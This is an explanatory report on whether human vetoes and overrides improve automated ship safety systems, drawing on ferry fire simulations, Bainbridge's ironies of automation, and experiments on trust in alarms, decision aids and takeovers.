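Prompt action against a real danger counts as zero cost. Without a veto, the machine's actions cost (1 − p)F·C per check on average, all of it from false activations. With a veto, the false activations cost only (1 − p)F·(1 − a)·C, but the true ones now cost pH·(b·M + (1 − b)·d), because the person stops some of them and the countdown delays the rest. Dangers that the detector misses cost the same either way and cancel out. The veto reduces expected harm if

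(1 − p)F·a·C > pH·(b·M + (1 − b)·d)

The left side is the harm that the veto prevents, and the right side is the harm that it causes.

This example uses the same rates as before, with a = 0.9, b = 0.1, C = 1 and M = 50, which are also illustrative values. If the loss from delay is 2, the veto prevents 0.0090 of harm per check and causes 0.0067, so it helps. If the loss from delay is 10, the veto still prevents 0.0090 but causes 0.0139, so it does more harm than good. The veto breaks even at a delay loss of about 4.5.

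The person's judgement matters as much as the delay. With d = 2, the veto stops being worthwhile once the person vetoes about 15 per cent of true activations. With these numbers, someone who can't tell true activations from false ones, and so vetoes the same share of each, always makes things worse. Someone who never vetoes only adds the delay. A veto is therefore most useful when the person has information that the machine lacks, such as that welders are working next to the smoke detector.

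The calculation assumes that the person's time has no value, that a vetoed false activation does no harm, and that wrongly vetoing a true activation is as bad as a miss. Its least realistic assumption is that a and b stay the same however often the machine is wrong. After ten needless countdowns, a person may well press "cancel" out of habit, which would raise b as well as a.

If the harm from a needless engine stop is 5 in a narrow channel instead of 1, the veto prevents 0.045 of harm per check and is worth having even when the loss from delay is 10. The engine's shutdown could then allow a veto in the channel but not in open water.

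A higher threshold might make the veto unnecessary. With the middle threshold from the table and a delay loss of 2, the total expected cost, including misses, is 0.0105 per check without a veto and 0.0082 with one. With the high threshold and no veto, it is 0.0040, and adding a veto would increase it. This result depends on the shape of the humps far from their centres, where engineers have the least data. Still, it suggests that a designer should try other thresholds before asking a person to catch the machine's mistakes.

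### A fire on the vehicle deck

To find d for a real emergency, a designer needs to know how fast the danger grows. Leroux and colleagues simulated fires on a ferry's closed vehicle deck, with ventilation at normal, half and double strength. They estimated how long a crew member could still safely approach a fire with a portable extinguisher. An approach counted as safe while conditions four metres from the fire were bearable, and heat was the first condition to become unbearable. The table gives times from ignition.

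| | Medium-growth fire | Fast-growth fire |
|---|---|---|
| First smoke detector responds | 60–72 s | 36–54 s |
| Second smoke detector responds | 61–90 s | 45–68 s |
| First heat detector responds | 351–477 s | 209–291 s |
| Safe approach ends | 395–445 s | 197–216 s |

The researchers assumed that the crew needs two to five minutes after the alarm to reach the fire and start fighting it. For a medium fire, even a five-minute response leaves at least 23 seconds to spare. For a fast fire, a two-minute response leaves 35 to 53 seconds, but three minutes is too long in every simulation. On an open deck, the detectors sometimes gave the crew no alarm at all when wind carried the smoke out through the side openings.

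Several things have to happen within those minutes. An officer on the bridge first has to work out where the alarm is, sometimes by matching section numbers on separate panels. The bridge crew then usually sends a *runner*, a crew member who goes to the detector to confirm the fire. The runner may have to find a way between tightly packed lorries and then report an exact position over a poor radio link. The bridge crew then decides whether to fight the fire by hand, release water, or both. The water comes from a *drencher*, a set of open nozzles above the deck, which crews usually operate by hand one section at a time.

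Leroux and colleagues found that crews are often reluctant to release the drencher water. They may lack the authority, be unfamiliar with the drencher room, or fear blame for a mistake. The water can also collect on the deck and make the ship less stable. Drawing on expert judgement, the researchers estimated that even after early detection, the decision comes too late to have a chance of putting the fire out in about 28 per cent of cases. The 90 per cent interval runs from about 17 to 44 per cent. After late detection, the estimate rises to just over 40 per cent.

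Once a fire is unsafe to approach, a person can no longer fight it with an extinguisher, but water from a drencher system can still work. LASH FIRE, an EU research project on ship fires that ran from 2019 to 2023, found that a drencher could contain an electric car fire on a simulated deck, according to Baird Maritime's *Efficacy of vessel drencher systems in relation to battery electric vehicle fires*. Cruise & Ferry's *How the industry is fighting electric fires on ferries* adds that this depends on crews releasing the right section in time. In tests described in IUMI's *BEV and ICEV fire suppression tests* (2023), a presentation to marine insurers, the testers started the water by hand when the fire reached 1.5 megawatts.

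That figure is a useful comparison, although the testers chose it and it does not mark the last moment at which water helps. The medium fire in the ferry simulations reaches 1 megawatt after five minutes and grows with the square of time. If the first detector responds after 72 seconds and the crew take five minutes to confirm the fire and release the water, the fire has reached about 1.5 megawatts. If the system waits for a second smoke detector and then starts a two-minute veto countdown, the water starts within three and a half minutes, with the fire at no more than about half a megawatt.

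Waiting much longer is also dangerous. A companion report in EMSA's *FIRESAFE II* estimates that fire could spread to the deck above in about ten minutes if there is no insulation and nobody has released the water. The crew also cannot count on the fire running out of air, which EMSA's first FIRESAFE study estimated would take more than 30 minutes even on a completely closed deck.

A second detector can confirm an alarm quickly. In the medium and fast fires it responded within 18 seconds of the first, while a runner needs minutes. It does not remove all false alarms, because one lorry's exhaust can set off two smoke detectors. Waiting for a heat detector would better prevent false alarms from exhaust, but would use up most or all of the time available to approach the fire safely.

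The ferry study also gives a rough idea of the loss from delay. In its risk model, the drencher puts out or suppresses the fire in 83 per cent of cases after an early decision and 22 per cent after a late one, so a late decision loses almost three-quarters of the benefit. If M is 50, d is about 37 when the countdown turns an early release into a late one. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the veto does more harm than good if the countdown does this in more than about one in eight real fires.

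An override may suit a drencher better than a veto. If the water starts at once and the crew can close the valve when they find no fire, a false activation results in a wet deck and a few minutes' work, and no countdown delays the water in a real fire. This would not work for extinguishing gas that can suffocate people on the deck, which is why gas systems have their own release rules.

A crew can also save time without automation. Leroux and colleagues reviewed 18 accident reports and found a recommendation to link the detectors directly to the drencher. They themselves favoured training more of the crew to release the water and giving them the authority to do so without fear of blame, which shortens the decision but still leaves it to a person. They judged this cost-effective on ferries with many passengers.

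### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation can make a person worse at using a veto, which makes the veto less useful. The classic argument for this is in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She wrote mainly about industrial plants such as chemical works, where an operator watches an automatic process and takes over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates whatever can be automated, which leaves the operator with the tasks that were too hard to automate.

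Taking over from an automated system requires skills the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly, with few actions, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct. The unpractised operator also can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy control. Manual takeover usually means something unusual has happened, so the operator needs above-average skill, even though lack of practice has probably left them less skilled.

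Operators also need time to build up knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over acts on very little information. An officer called to a ship's bridge by an alarm is in the same position.

Even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail in obvious ways.

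Her objection that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" applies directly to vetoes. If a computer decides faster than a person and considers more factors, the person cannot verify each decision in time and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. But if the designer chose the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail.

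This argument is convincing when the person and the machine have the same information, because the person can only repeat the calculation more slowly. It is weaker when the person knows something the machine doesn't. An officer who knows that welders are working on the vehicle deck can correct the smoke detector, even if the officer is no better at detecting smoke.

Bainbridge supports automating some final decisions. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Manual shutdown is reasonable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Where a failure develops within seconds and without warning, she considers a reliable automatic response necessary, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues that the plant should not be built. For failures that develop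 at speeds between these two, well-rehearsed manual responses can gain time, provided that operators practise them often on a realistic simulator.

A ship's engine does not fit neatly into one of these cases, because stopping it automatically in a channel ends one emergency but may start another that needs manual skill.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many later researchers have predicted from such arguments that the more of a task a machine does, the worse people perform when it fails. Some of the evidence fits this prediction. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist. Simulator studies have since measured how long people take to regain control. But there are several reasons to doubt that the prediction holds in general, or at least that it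 means less automation is safer.

Performance during failures is only part of overall performance. Suppose a crew working by hand mishandles 10 emergencies in 100. A machine then handles 99 of every 100 correctly, and the crew, now out of practice, mishandles half of the rest. The crew's error rate has risen fivefold, from 10% to 50%, but the number of mishandled emergencies has fallen from 10 to 0.5 per 100. If all emergencies are equally serious, automation in this invented example stops being an improvement only when the machine fails in 20 emergencies out of 100.

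In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with help from a decision aid that gave correct advice on either 65 or 90 per cent of them. Participants with the more reliable aid made faster and more accurate decisions overall. However, high reliability can lead people to accept an aid's rare errors uncritically, and showing more of the aid's reasoning did not remove that problem.

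The study also describes a theoretical argument for checking a reliable machine less. Checking takes time and attention, and each check finds fewer errors when the machine is nearly always right. On this view, some of what looks like complacency is a reasonable use of attention. The argument holds only if people's trust matches the machine's actual reliability, and if a rare error does not do much more harm than a common success does good. An officer who accepts a wrong "no fire" may lose the ship, which is far more than a participant loses by sending the wrong vehicle on a simulated mission.

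Another objection is that "more" automation can mean different things. Automating fire detection and automating water release both add automation, but they leave the crew with different work when they fail. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about levels of automation also apply here. A prediction based only on the level would be the same for a failed smoke detector, which leaves the crew unaware of the fire, and a failed drencher valve, which leaves them with a fire they know about and a valve to open by hand.

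How much practice people lose to automation also depends on how often they would have done the task themselves. Crews steer and dock on every crossing, so automating these tasks takes away a great deal of practice, and Bainbridge's argument applies fully. One remedy she suggests is a short period of hands-on control in each shift, similar to how ferry crews make newcomers learn to sail by hand. Serious fires on vehicle decks are so rare that most crews will never fight one, so an automatic drencher would take away almost no real experience. Crews would need drills in releasing the water by hand with or without automation.

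## Experiments with automated alarms and advice

Whether a veto reduces harm depends on how often people accept a machine's correct decisions and how often they stop its wrong ones. Laboratory experiments can measure both, because the experimenter chooses which alarms or recommendations will be wrong and records how people respond. Most participants have been students doing a task they learned the same day, so the results are better evidence of which kind of mistake people tend to make than of how often a ship's officer would make it.

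### A good aid that students used too little

Wiczorek and Meyer asked 80 students at Tel Aviv University to inspect factory products on a screen. Each picture showed vertical bars, and the bars of faulty products tended to differ in length from those of intact ones. The students first sorted 60 products by eye, then 200 with an aid that displayed a red "Sort out" or a green "Pass" one second after the picture appeared. The aid was right 90 per cent of the time for half of the students and 70 per cent of the time for the other half. Within each half, some students learned after every decision whether they had been right. Students gained ten points for each correct decision and lost ten for each wrong one, and each point was a ticket in a small lottery.

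The table shows sensitivity, which is the distance between the two humps in standard deviations. The percentages show approximately how many decisions someone would get right if they didn't lean towards either answer.

| | Good aid | Weak aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 2.6 (90%) | 1.05 (70%) |
| Students alone | 1.8 (81%) | 1.8 (81%) |
| Together, without feedback | 2.0 (84%) | 1.6 (79%) |
| Together, with feedback | 2.5 (89%) | 1.6 (79%) |

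Without feedback, students with the good aid followed it too little. They did not do detectably better than students working alone, and would have scored higher by always pressing the button the aid named. Students with the weak aid followed it too much and did worse than they had done by themselves.

These results only partly fit a popular theory that people compare their trust in a machine with their confidence in themselves and go with whichever is greater. Students trusted the good aid about as much as themselves (3.35 against 3.48 on five-point scales), although it was clearly better than they were, which could explain why they underused it. But they still followed some of the weak aid's advice, despite rating their trust in it at only 2.53. Students' confidence in their own judgement also did not predict how much they followed either aid.

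Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that the students treated the aid as a teammate. The students may have felt that they ought to contribute something themselves and that any assistant's advice deserved some weight. People seem to treat human advisers similarly. In an earlier study they cite, experts accepted about 20 per cent of novices' advice, while novices accepted no more than 40 per cent of the advice they were offered. The teammate explanation is plausible, but Wiczorek and Meyer arrived at it after seeing the results and did not ask the students how they saw their role.

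Feedback led students to follow the good aid more, whether its advice was "Sort out" or "Pass". Contrary to the paper's abstract, it did not change their ratings of how much they trusted the aid. Crews at sea get less complete feedback. An engineer who goes below after an alarm soon finds out whether it was false, but one who stays in bed because the panel is silent gets no confirmation that the silence was correct. Crews therefore learn from experience about false alarms much faster than about misses.

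### Telling people how often an alarm is false

If crews learn poorly from experience how often an alarm is wrong, someone could tell them. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this with naval mines in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. Navies search the seabed with sonar, and software marks possible mines for an operator to check. The participants were 70 novices from Dalhousie University in Canada, with an average age of 20. They looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one, and clicked either on the mine or on a box marked "NO MINE".

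The software drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It was right on 83 per cent of images at both of its settings, but the researchers varied the balance between false alarms and missed mines. At the low setting, it gave a false alarm on 12 per cent of the images without a mine and missed 22 per cent of the mines. At the high setting, it gave false alarms on 24 per cent and missed 10 per cent. Each participant used each setting for 100 images. The researchers told only one group the false-alarm rate beforehand, and during these images they told nobody whether their answers were right.

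Uninformed participants reported mines more readily at the high setting, although mines were no more common. Participants who knew the rate answered much the same way at both settings and trusted the software more overall, but they were not detectably better at finding mines. The software was not much help anyway, since after some practice participants were right on 84 per cent of images without it and on 81 or 82 per cent with it.

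More false alarms made the uninformed participants more willing to report a mine, the reverse of the cry wolf effect, probably because most of the alarms were true. Half the images contained a mine, and 87 per cent of alarms were correct at the low setting and 79 per cent at the high one, so participants had little reason to ignore alarms at either setting. When danger is rare, most alarms can be false, and telling a crew so might keep them from overreacting or might lead them to ignore alarms. The mine experiment cannot show which, because its participants were never told that most alarms were false.

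Knocton and colleagues suggest that future experiments tell people how likely an alarm is to be true, as well as how often the system gives a false one. The likelihood would be more useful to an engineer, because a low false-alarm rate sounds reassuring even when most alarms are false.

### Are false alarms more damaging than misses?

If false alarms weakened only compliance and misses weakened only reliance, a designer could move the alarm threshold to choose which of the two to weaken.

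In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether compliance and reliance are separate effects. Thirty-two undergraduates did a tracking task while monitoring a system with help from an automated aid. An aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, which suggests the two are not fully independent, and it hurt overall performance more.

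One explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. Someone who responds to an alarm and finds nothing has seen the machine fail, and may then doubt everything it does, even when it gives no alarm. People notice a miss only if they discover the danger some other way. The mine experiment is consistent with this explanation. Its high setting replaced six misses with six false alarms in every 100 images, and trust did not change detectably. Participants received no feedback, so they could not be sure which alarms were false.

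Results from driving are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes two experiments with warning sounds. In the first, the system's only errors were misses. In the second, it also gave false alarms, and participants ignored the warnings at both higher and lower levels of reliability. The paper compares this with earlier simulator studies, some of which found that drivers complied less as false alarms became more common, while others found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. In one experiment, false alarms had an advantage over perfect warnings, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

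Distrusting an alarm does no harm if a person can watch for the danger directly, as a driver can by looking at the road. A sleeping engineer can't do this, so if false alarms lead the engineer to ignore the panel, nobody is monitoring the oil pressure.

A system can also harm people's judgement by reassuring them. In *The message matters*, participants searched medical images for cancers, which were rare, with a computer aid that advised "Recall" or "No Recall". They missed more cancers when the message was "No Recall". The study describes this as over-reliance, but part of the difference may be due to "Recall" messages helping, since they give even a careful reader a reason to look again. Researchers need to compare each message with no message to separate the harm from the help.

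### Steering advice that breaks a familiar rule

An alarm leaves people to decide what to do, whereas a decision aid recommends an action to people who may already have their own view. The assistant in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* always gave correct advice, but Caskade, a simulated aid used in a series of American experiments, was sometimes wrong.

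In the Caskade task, a participant steers a ship on a screen while another ship approaches. Participants first learn simplified versions of two collision regulations. The ship that has the other on its right must keep clear, and it should pass behind the other, which usually means turning right. Caskade then recommends turning right, turning left or staying on course. Sometimes its best option is a left turn across the other ship's path, which goes against the rule.

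*Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020) reports the first two experiments. In one, Caskade recommended the turn that left the most distance between the ships. In the other, it also considered efficiency and the rules. In both, participants relied on it heavily but not completely. They were more willing to follow recommendations that agreed with the rules, even when the recommendations left less distance between the ships.

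*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports two more experiments. The first had 72 psychology undergraduates, who took part online for course credit. Each saw 40 encounters, 32 of which required a turn. Caskade gave its advice after 16 seconds, and the participant then had eight seconds to pause the ships and choose a wide or narrow turn in either direction. Caskade's advice was wrong in four of the 32 cases. Participants knew it was imperfect, but not how often it failed.

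Participants followed 82 per cent of the automated system's correct recommendations to turn right and 61 per cent of those to turn left. The ships were about 61 pixels apart on average when participants followed correct advice, and 32 pixels apart when they rejected it.

The rule probably had such influence because it is easy to apply. Anyone can see at once whether a turn is to the right, but working out which of two turns will leave more room takes a difficult mental calculation, particularly when both ships are moving and one may be on a curved path. The fault in left-turn advice is therefore easier to see than its benefit. Pharmer and colleagues connect this with a general preference for either-or categories over continuous quantities.

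Refusing such advice at sea could be wiser than it looks in the experiment. Collision rules let each crew predict what the other will do. Caskade's calculation included the distance between the ships, the detour and the rule, but not the chance that the other captain would be surprised and turn the wrong way. An officer who refuses to cross another ship's bow may be allowing for what the other crew expects, as the Norwegian ferry captains did when they gave way to cruise ships.

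More worryingly, participants rejected Caskade's advice quite often but were not good at spotting which advice to reject. They followed it 68 per cent of the time in the four cases where it was wrong, against 72 per cent when its turn advice was correct. If they had been vetoing Caskade's actions instead of choosing their own, they would have stopped 32 per cent of the wrong turns and 28 per cent of the right ones, which is little better than vetoing at random.

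### What explanations changed

Researchers often propose *transparency*, which means explaining to people how a system reaches its advice, to help them tell good advice from bad. Pharmer and colleagues tried two forms of it. In their first experiment, the instructions explained that Caskade took the collision rules into account. Pharmer and colleagues argue that this made participants more willing to accept a left turn, because people who know that the aid has considered a rule can see its advice as a reasoned exception.

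The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers had no group without the explanation, so they compared their participants with those in the 2020 study. The paper gives that study's compliance with left-turn advice as 63 per cent in one place and 48 per cent in another. The new figure of 61 per cent is an increase only if the 48 per cent figure is correct. The explanation was also not the only change. *Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance* (Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the same experiment, describes it as a test of adding the rules and incentives to the decision aid. The 2025 paper also contradicts itself on the ships' safety, first reporting an improvement and later reporting none.

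The second experiment was a fairer test because the researchers randomly chose which participants saw the extra information. They recruited 56 psychology undergraduates and showed half of them Caskade's confidence in each recommendation. This time Caskade's turn advice was right in 24 of 32 cases, with more mistakes in the harder ones, where the two possible turns would leave similar distances. The table combines both groups.

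| Difficulty | Encounters | Confidence shown | Advice correct | Participants followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| High | 12 | 65–69% | 58% | 64% |

Displaying the confidence made no detectable difference to how often participants followed the advice, how far apart the ships passed or how much they trusted Caskade. Participants who saw it followed 61 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 51 per cent for those who didn't. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the display helped people catch errors.

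The display had little chance of helping. Its figures ranged only from 65 to 80 per cent, while the advice was right between 58 and 100 per cent of the time. With two directions to choose from, someone who has no better information should follow the advice whether it is 65 or 80 per cent likely to be right. A confidence figure is useful if people can use it to decide when to take over, or if they have evidence of their own to weigh against it. These students had little such evidence in the hard cases, because the difference between the turns was difficult to see.

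The researchers expected people to rely on the aid more when the task was difficult, but people relied on it less. They infer that participants noticed more errors in the hard cases and lost trust, but they measured trust only once, at the end, so they could not check whether it changed with difficulty. Following advice only about as often as it is right is a poor strategy unless the advice people reject is the advice that is wrong. In the hard encounters, someone who followed a random 64 per cent of the advice would have chosen the correct direction 52 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for someone who always followed it.

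It is also unclear how bad the "wrong" advice was. Participants who followed it passed farther from the other ship (56 to 58 pixels on average) than those who rejected it (within about 21 pixels). The researchers defined wrong advice by a combined score for distance, efficiency and compliance with the rules, so the error may have been in something other than distance. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether people can catch advice that would cause a collision.

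Gegoff and colleagues had more success with a different kind of transparency in their experiment on uncrewed vehicles, where the aid was right either 65 or 90 per cent of the time. The participants were students and members of the local community. All of them saw how the aid scored each vehicle, and half also saw which hazards it had included and how many points it had added or taken off for each. If the aid left out a thunderstorm on a vehicle's route, the storm's symbol was missing from the chart. A participant could find that mistake by comparing the chart with the map, but could not have found it from a confidence figure.

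With the extra detail, participants accepted good advice and correctly judged the information behind it in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 88 per cent without it. Their correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18. The detail particularly helped those with the less reliable aid, who otherwise rejected too much of its good advice.

The extra detail did not help people catch the wrong recommendations. Participants with the more reliable aid rejected 65 per cent of these with the detail and 67 per cent without it. Participants who had the detail and the less reliable aid rejected 76 per cent. People with the more reliable aid may have checked its advice less, but the researchers did not track where participants looked, so some may have studied the chart and misunderstood it.

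Together, the two studies suggest that information helps only when a person can use it to check the advice and does so. They do not show that confidence figures are useless in general. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which Pharmer and colleagues cite, found that transparency generally made people working with automation faster and more accurate.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 professional navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that includes this experiment, the system's transparency affected how well they understood the situation and performed the task, without a detectable effect on their mental workload. This is encouraging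 for remote supervision, where someone ashore has to understand what a ship is about to do. But the navigators' task was to interpret the system's information, and overruling a machine takes more than understanding its plan.

### Following a robot through smoke

Participants in these experiments lost points for bad decisions. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) instead tested what people would do in an apparent emergency. A robot first guided each participant in an ordinary navigation task, and it performed badly for half of them. A few minutes later, the researchers set off a fire alarm and filled the area with artificial smoke, and the robot offered to show the way out. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had just seen it perform poorly. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit,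 and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

All 26 participants followed the robot, which is striking, but the result is compatible with as many as one person in nine refusing in a larger group. The participants may have followed because smoke left them little time to compare routes, or because they assumed that a robot in an emergency was part of the building's safety equipment. They may also have suspected that the fire was staged and that the experimenter wanted them to follow. Researchers cannot rule out this last explanation by putting people in real danger.

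The same team got a different result in a virtual maze. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) found that trust in a robot fell sharply after it had guided people poorly, and that trust was closely linked to whether they chose its guidance again. The setting, the risk and the robot's behaviour all differed from those in the smoke experiment, but the contrast is still a reason to be cautious about predicting behaviour in smoke from choices on a screen. People who lose trust in a robot after a mistake when they have time to think may still follow it when an alarm is ringing.

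Ferry passengers resemble these participants more than ships' officers do. They seldom know the ship well, and they have no training in judging whether an evacuation sign is working. The smoke experiment suggests that many would follow illuminated arrows even if the arrows directed them towards the fire. An officer who could change the arrows would then be a more dependable safeguard than the passengers' judgement.

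### When people follow too little and too much

People follow a machine too little if following it more would have improved their results, and too much if following it less would have. Which of these is true depends on how good they are at the task themselves. The novices who looked for mines were about as accurate as their software, so following or ignoring it would have made little difference to their overall score. The Tel Aviv students needed to follow the good aid more and the weak aid less, but they could not tell by how much without comparing the aid's record with their own.

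People are most likely to underuse a machine when they can easily see its faults but not its advantages. A false alarm or a turn that breaks a rule is obvious, while the benefit of many slightly better decisions shows up only in the overall results. People are more likely to overuse a machine when checking it takes effort and seldom finds an error, or when danger leaves no time to check. The same engineer could do both in one night, by ignoring a true alarm after a run of false ones and then accepting a mistaken "pressure normal" message because that message had always been right before.

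Designers cannot reliably identify these people by asking how much they trust the machine. Trust accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in how often participants followed the advice in the first of the 2025 Caskade experiments, and for between a third and a half in the second. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which found no significant link between trust and behaviour across individuals. It found that changes in a machine's reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected behaviour. After a run of errors, people's opinion of a system may therefore fall much further than their use of it.

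Whether a choice in the laboratory is a mistake also depends on the payoffs. In the Tel Aviv experiment, passing a faulty product carried the same penalty as discarding a good one. When the good aid said "Pass", there was still a 10 per cent chance that the product was faulty. If the penalty were 50 points for passing a faulty product and 1 point for discarding a good one, the expected loss would be 5 points from passing the product and 0.9 from discarding it. A student who overruled the aid and discarded the product would then be making the better choice, unless the bars gave strong evidence that it was intact. In the experiment, however, the same behaviour counts as using the aid too little. An officer may check a silent fire panel more often than a student would because the officer has more to lose from missing a fire.

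It is also unclear whether higher stakes would make people rely more or less on help. Wiczorek and Meyer mention one study in which people did more of a task by hand as the risk rose, and another in which they took more advice from other people when the task was important.

Professional experience could also make people better or worse at judging a system's output. Knocton and colleagues expect trained sonar operators to spot the software's errors more quickly than novices do. But officers who have followed the collision rules for twenty years may be even more reluctant than students to accept advice to turn left, whether the advice is good or bad.

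The biggest difference from work on a ship may be the amount of practice. The Tel Aviv students received 200 recommendations within an hour, after 80 in training. A crew whose fire detectors give one alarm a month would need almost 17 years to see 200 alarms, and few people stay on one ship that long. Students with constant feedback learned to rely on a good aid almost as much as its accuracy justified. Crews are unlikely to learn this from experience alone, so they depend much more on someone recording how often the alarm has been right and telling them.

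## Simulator studies of people supervising and taking over

The students in those experiments were already looking at the screen when each recommendation arrived. Someone supervising a ship that steers itself may have had nothing to do for hours before having to take control. To take over, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, choose a response, carry it out and confirm that it has worked. All five steps have to fit into the time budget, and a mistake at one can undo the others.

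Supervisors notice a problem more easily if the machine detects its own difficulty and alerts them. If it fails without detecting the failure, they have to spot the problem unaided. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) points out that the human error, a failure to take control, is the same in both cases but has different causes.

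### A compass that drifted for eleven minutes

In a bridge-simulator experiment published in 2022, 14 qualified officers and 14 cadets near the end of their training each kept watch alone on a simulated bulk carrier, in daylight and light traffic. They also had quizzes, a worksheet and a logbook to fill in, like the paperwork of a real watch. After the ship passed an oncoming vessel, its gyrocompass began to drift. The autopilot followed the compass, so the ship slowly turned while the display still showed it heading due north.

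Participants could have noticed the clouds moving across the windows, other ships appearing in the wrong places or the magnetic compass clicking. An alarm sounded after 414 seconds, when the ship was 20 degrees off course. The exercise ended 660 seconds after the drift began, by which time a ship at 14 knots would have travelled about 2.6 nautical miles.

Seven participants reacted before the alarm, the fastest after 213 seconds. Of the other 21, only five reacted in the four minutes remaining after the alarm sounded, and 16 never did. The drift was hard to notice because the instruments agreed with each other, but that does not explain why so many people failed to act on the alarm.

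Paperwork may be part of the explanation. Of the people who completed more than half of it, only one reacted to the fault, and only after the alarm. But noticing the fault could also have led people to complete less paperwork, since they had to stop filling in forms to deal with it.

Participants did the drift exercise either before or after one in which a fire alarm went off every 90 seconds as part of a routine test. Nine of those who started with the fire exercise caught the drift, compared with three of those who started with the drift exercise. The researchers suggest that the repeated alarms may have made people more alert, rather than dulling their responses. Participants who did the drift exercise second had also had more practice with the simulator, and perhaps more reason to suspect a trick.

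The researchers recommend more training, and note that the fastest participant had completed a navigation course a week earlier. Their other results give little support for this recommendation. Five of the 14 participants with extra training in automated systems caught the fault, compared with seven of the 14 without it.

### Understanding the fault and checking the repair

Participants who reacted typically switched to manual steering, corrected the course and then switched the autopilot back on, but it was still following a faulty compass. To check whether they had fixed the problem, they would have had to compare the gyrocompass with the magnetic compass or watch whether the ship turned again. If an experiment measures only the time to the first correct action, such a takeover counts as a success.

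Another simulator experiment tested a veto. Seven deck officers each supervised a small container ship in eight situations based on real traffic in a Norwegian fjord. The system called the officer to the bridge and showed a planned manoeuvre on a chart. The manoeuvre would begin one to two minutes later unless the officer intervened. The researchers had prepared the plans in advance, and independent experts had judged that half of them needed an intervention.

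One officer intervened in seven of the eight situations, stopping every bad plan but also three of the four good ones. Another intervened only twice, so at least two bad plans went ahead. The officers did well when the traffic was simple and the reason for the plan was obvious. In one of the harder situations, five of the seven officers stopped a plan that the experts considered sound. A ferry in that situation had given way to a larger cruise ship even though the rules gave the ferry priority. Some of the ferry captains in Aalberg's fieldwork said they did the same.

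Real systems should produce far fewer bad plans than this one. If only one plan in a hundred were bad, an officer who stopped three-quarters of the good ones would interrupt about 74 good plans for every bad one. The experiment also called the officers to the bridge, which made noticing easy, so it mainly tested whether they could understand and choose in time.

In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a University of Southampton thesis about uncrewed ships, Lynch (2025) argues that remote operators depend more on their equipment because they lack the physical cues they would have on board. A captain ashore would not notice an odd vibration unless the ship had a sensor for it and the control room could convey it.

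Lynch identified seven factors in how people and machines make decisions together, which are decision support, trust, transparency, teamwork, the allocation of roles, accountability and situational awareness (knowing what is happening around the ship and what is likely to happen next). Lynch also used interviews to develop principles for design and training, such as helping operators form accurate expectations of the automation and recover a ship after a fault. These methods can improve a control room before anyone builds it, which is useful while few exist to study, but they do not measure how long a takeover takes.

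### Twenty seconds or a minute

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested takeovers with 32 participants, who were either navigators or people who play video games. Each monitored one or three simulated vessels for 5 or 30 minutes, and then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with an emergency. Only some had a decision support system. Everyone handled two emergencies, first one that the automation detected and handed over, then one that they had to detect themselves.

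Participants performed worse when they had less time, three vessels instead of one, or no decision support. The length of the monitoring period affected how bored they were but had only minor effects on performance. Neither the navigators nor the gamers outperformed the other group. This is less surprising for a short, unfamiliar task on a screen than it would be for a whole voyage, where a navigator's experience could matter more.

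Cheng and colleagues ranked a similar set of factors. They listed the operator's and the machine's tasks in sequence to find where the operator could make a mistake. They then used data from a virtual experiment modelled on the autonomous ferry *milliAmpere2* to build a Bayesian network, which estimates how the probability of each error changes with the conditions. Available time had the largest effect on takeovers, followed by the complexity of the task and whether the operator was warned beforehand. Boredom had a significant effect only in combination with available time, and experience had none.

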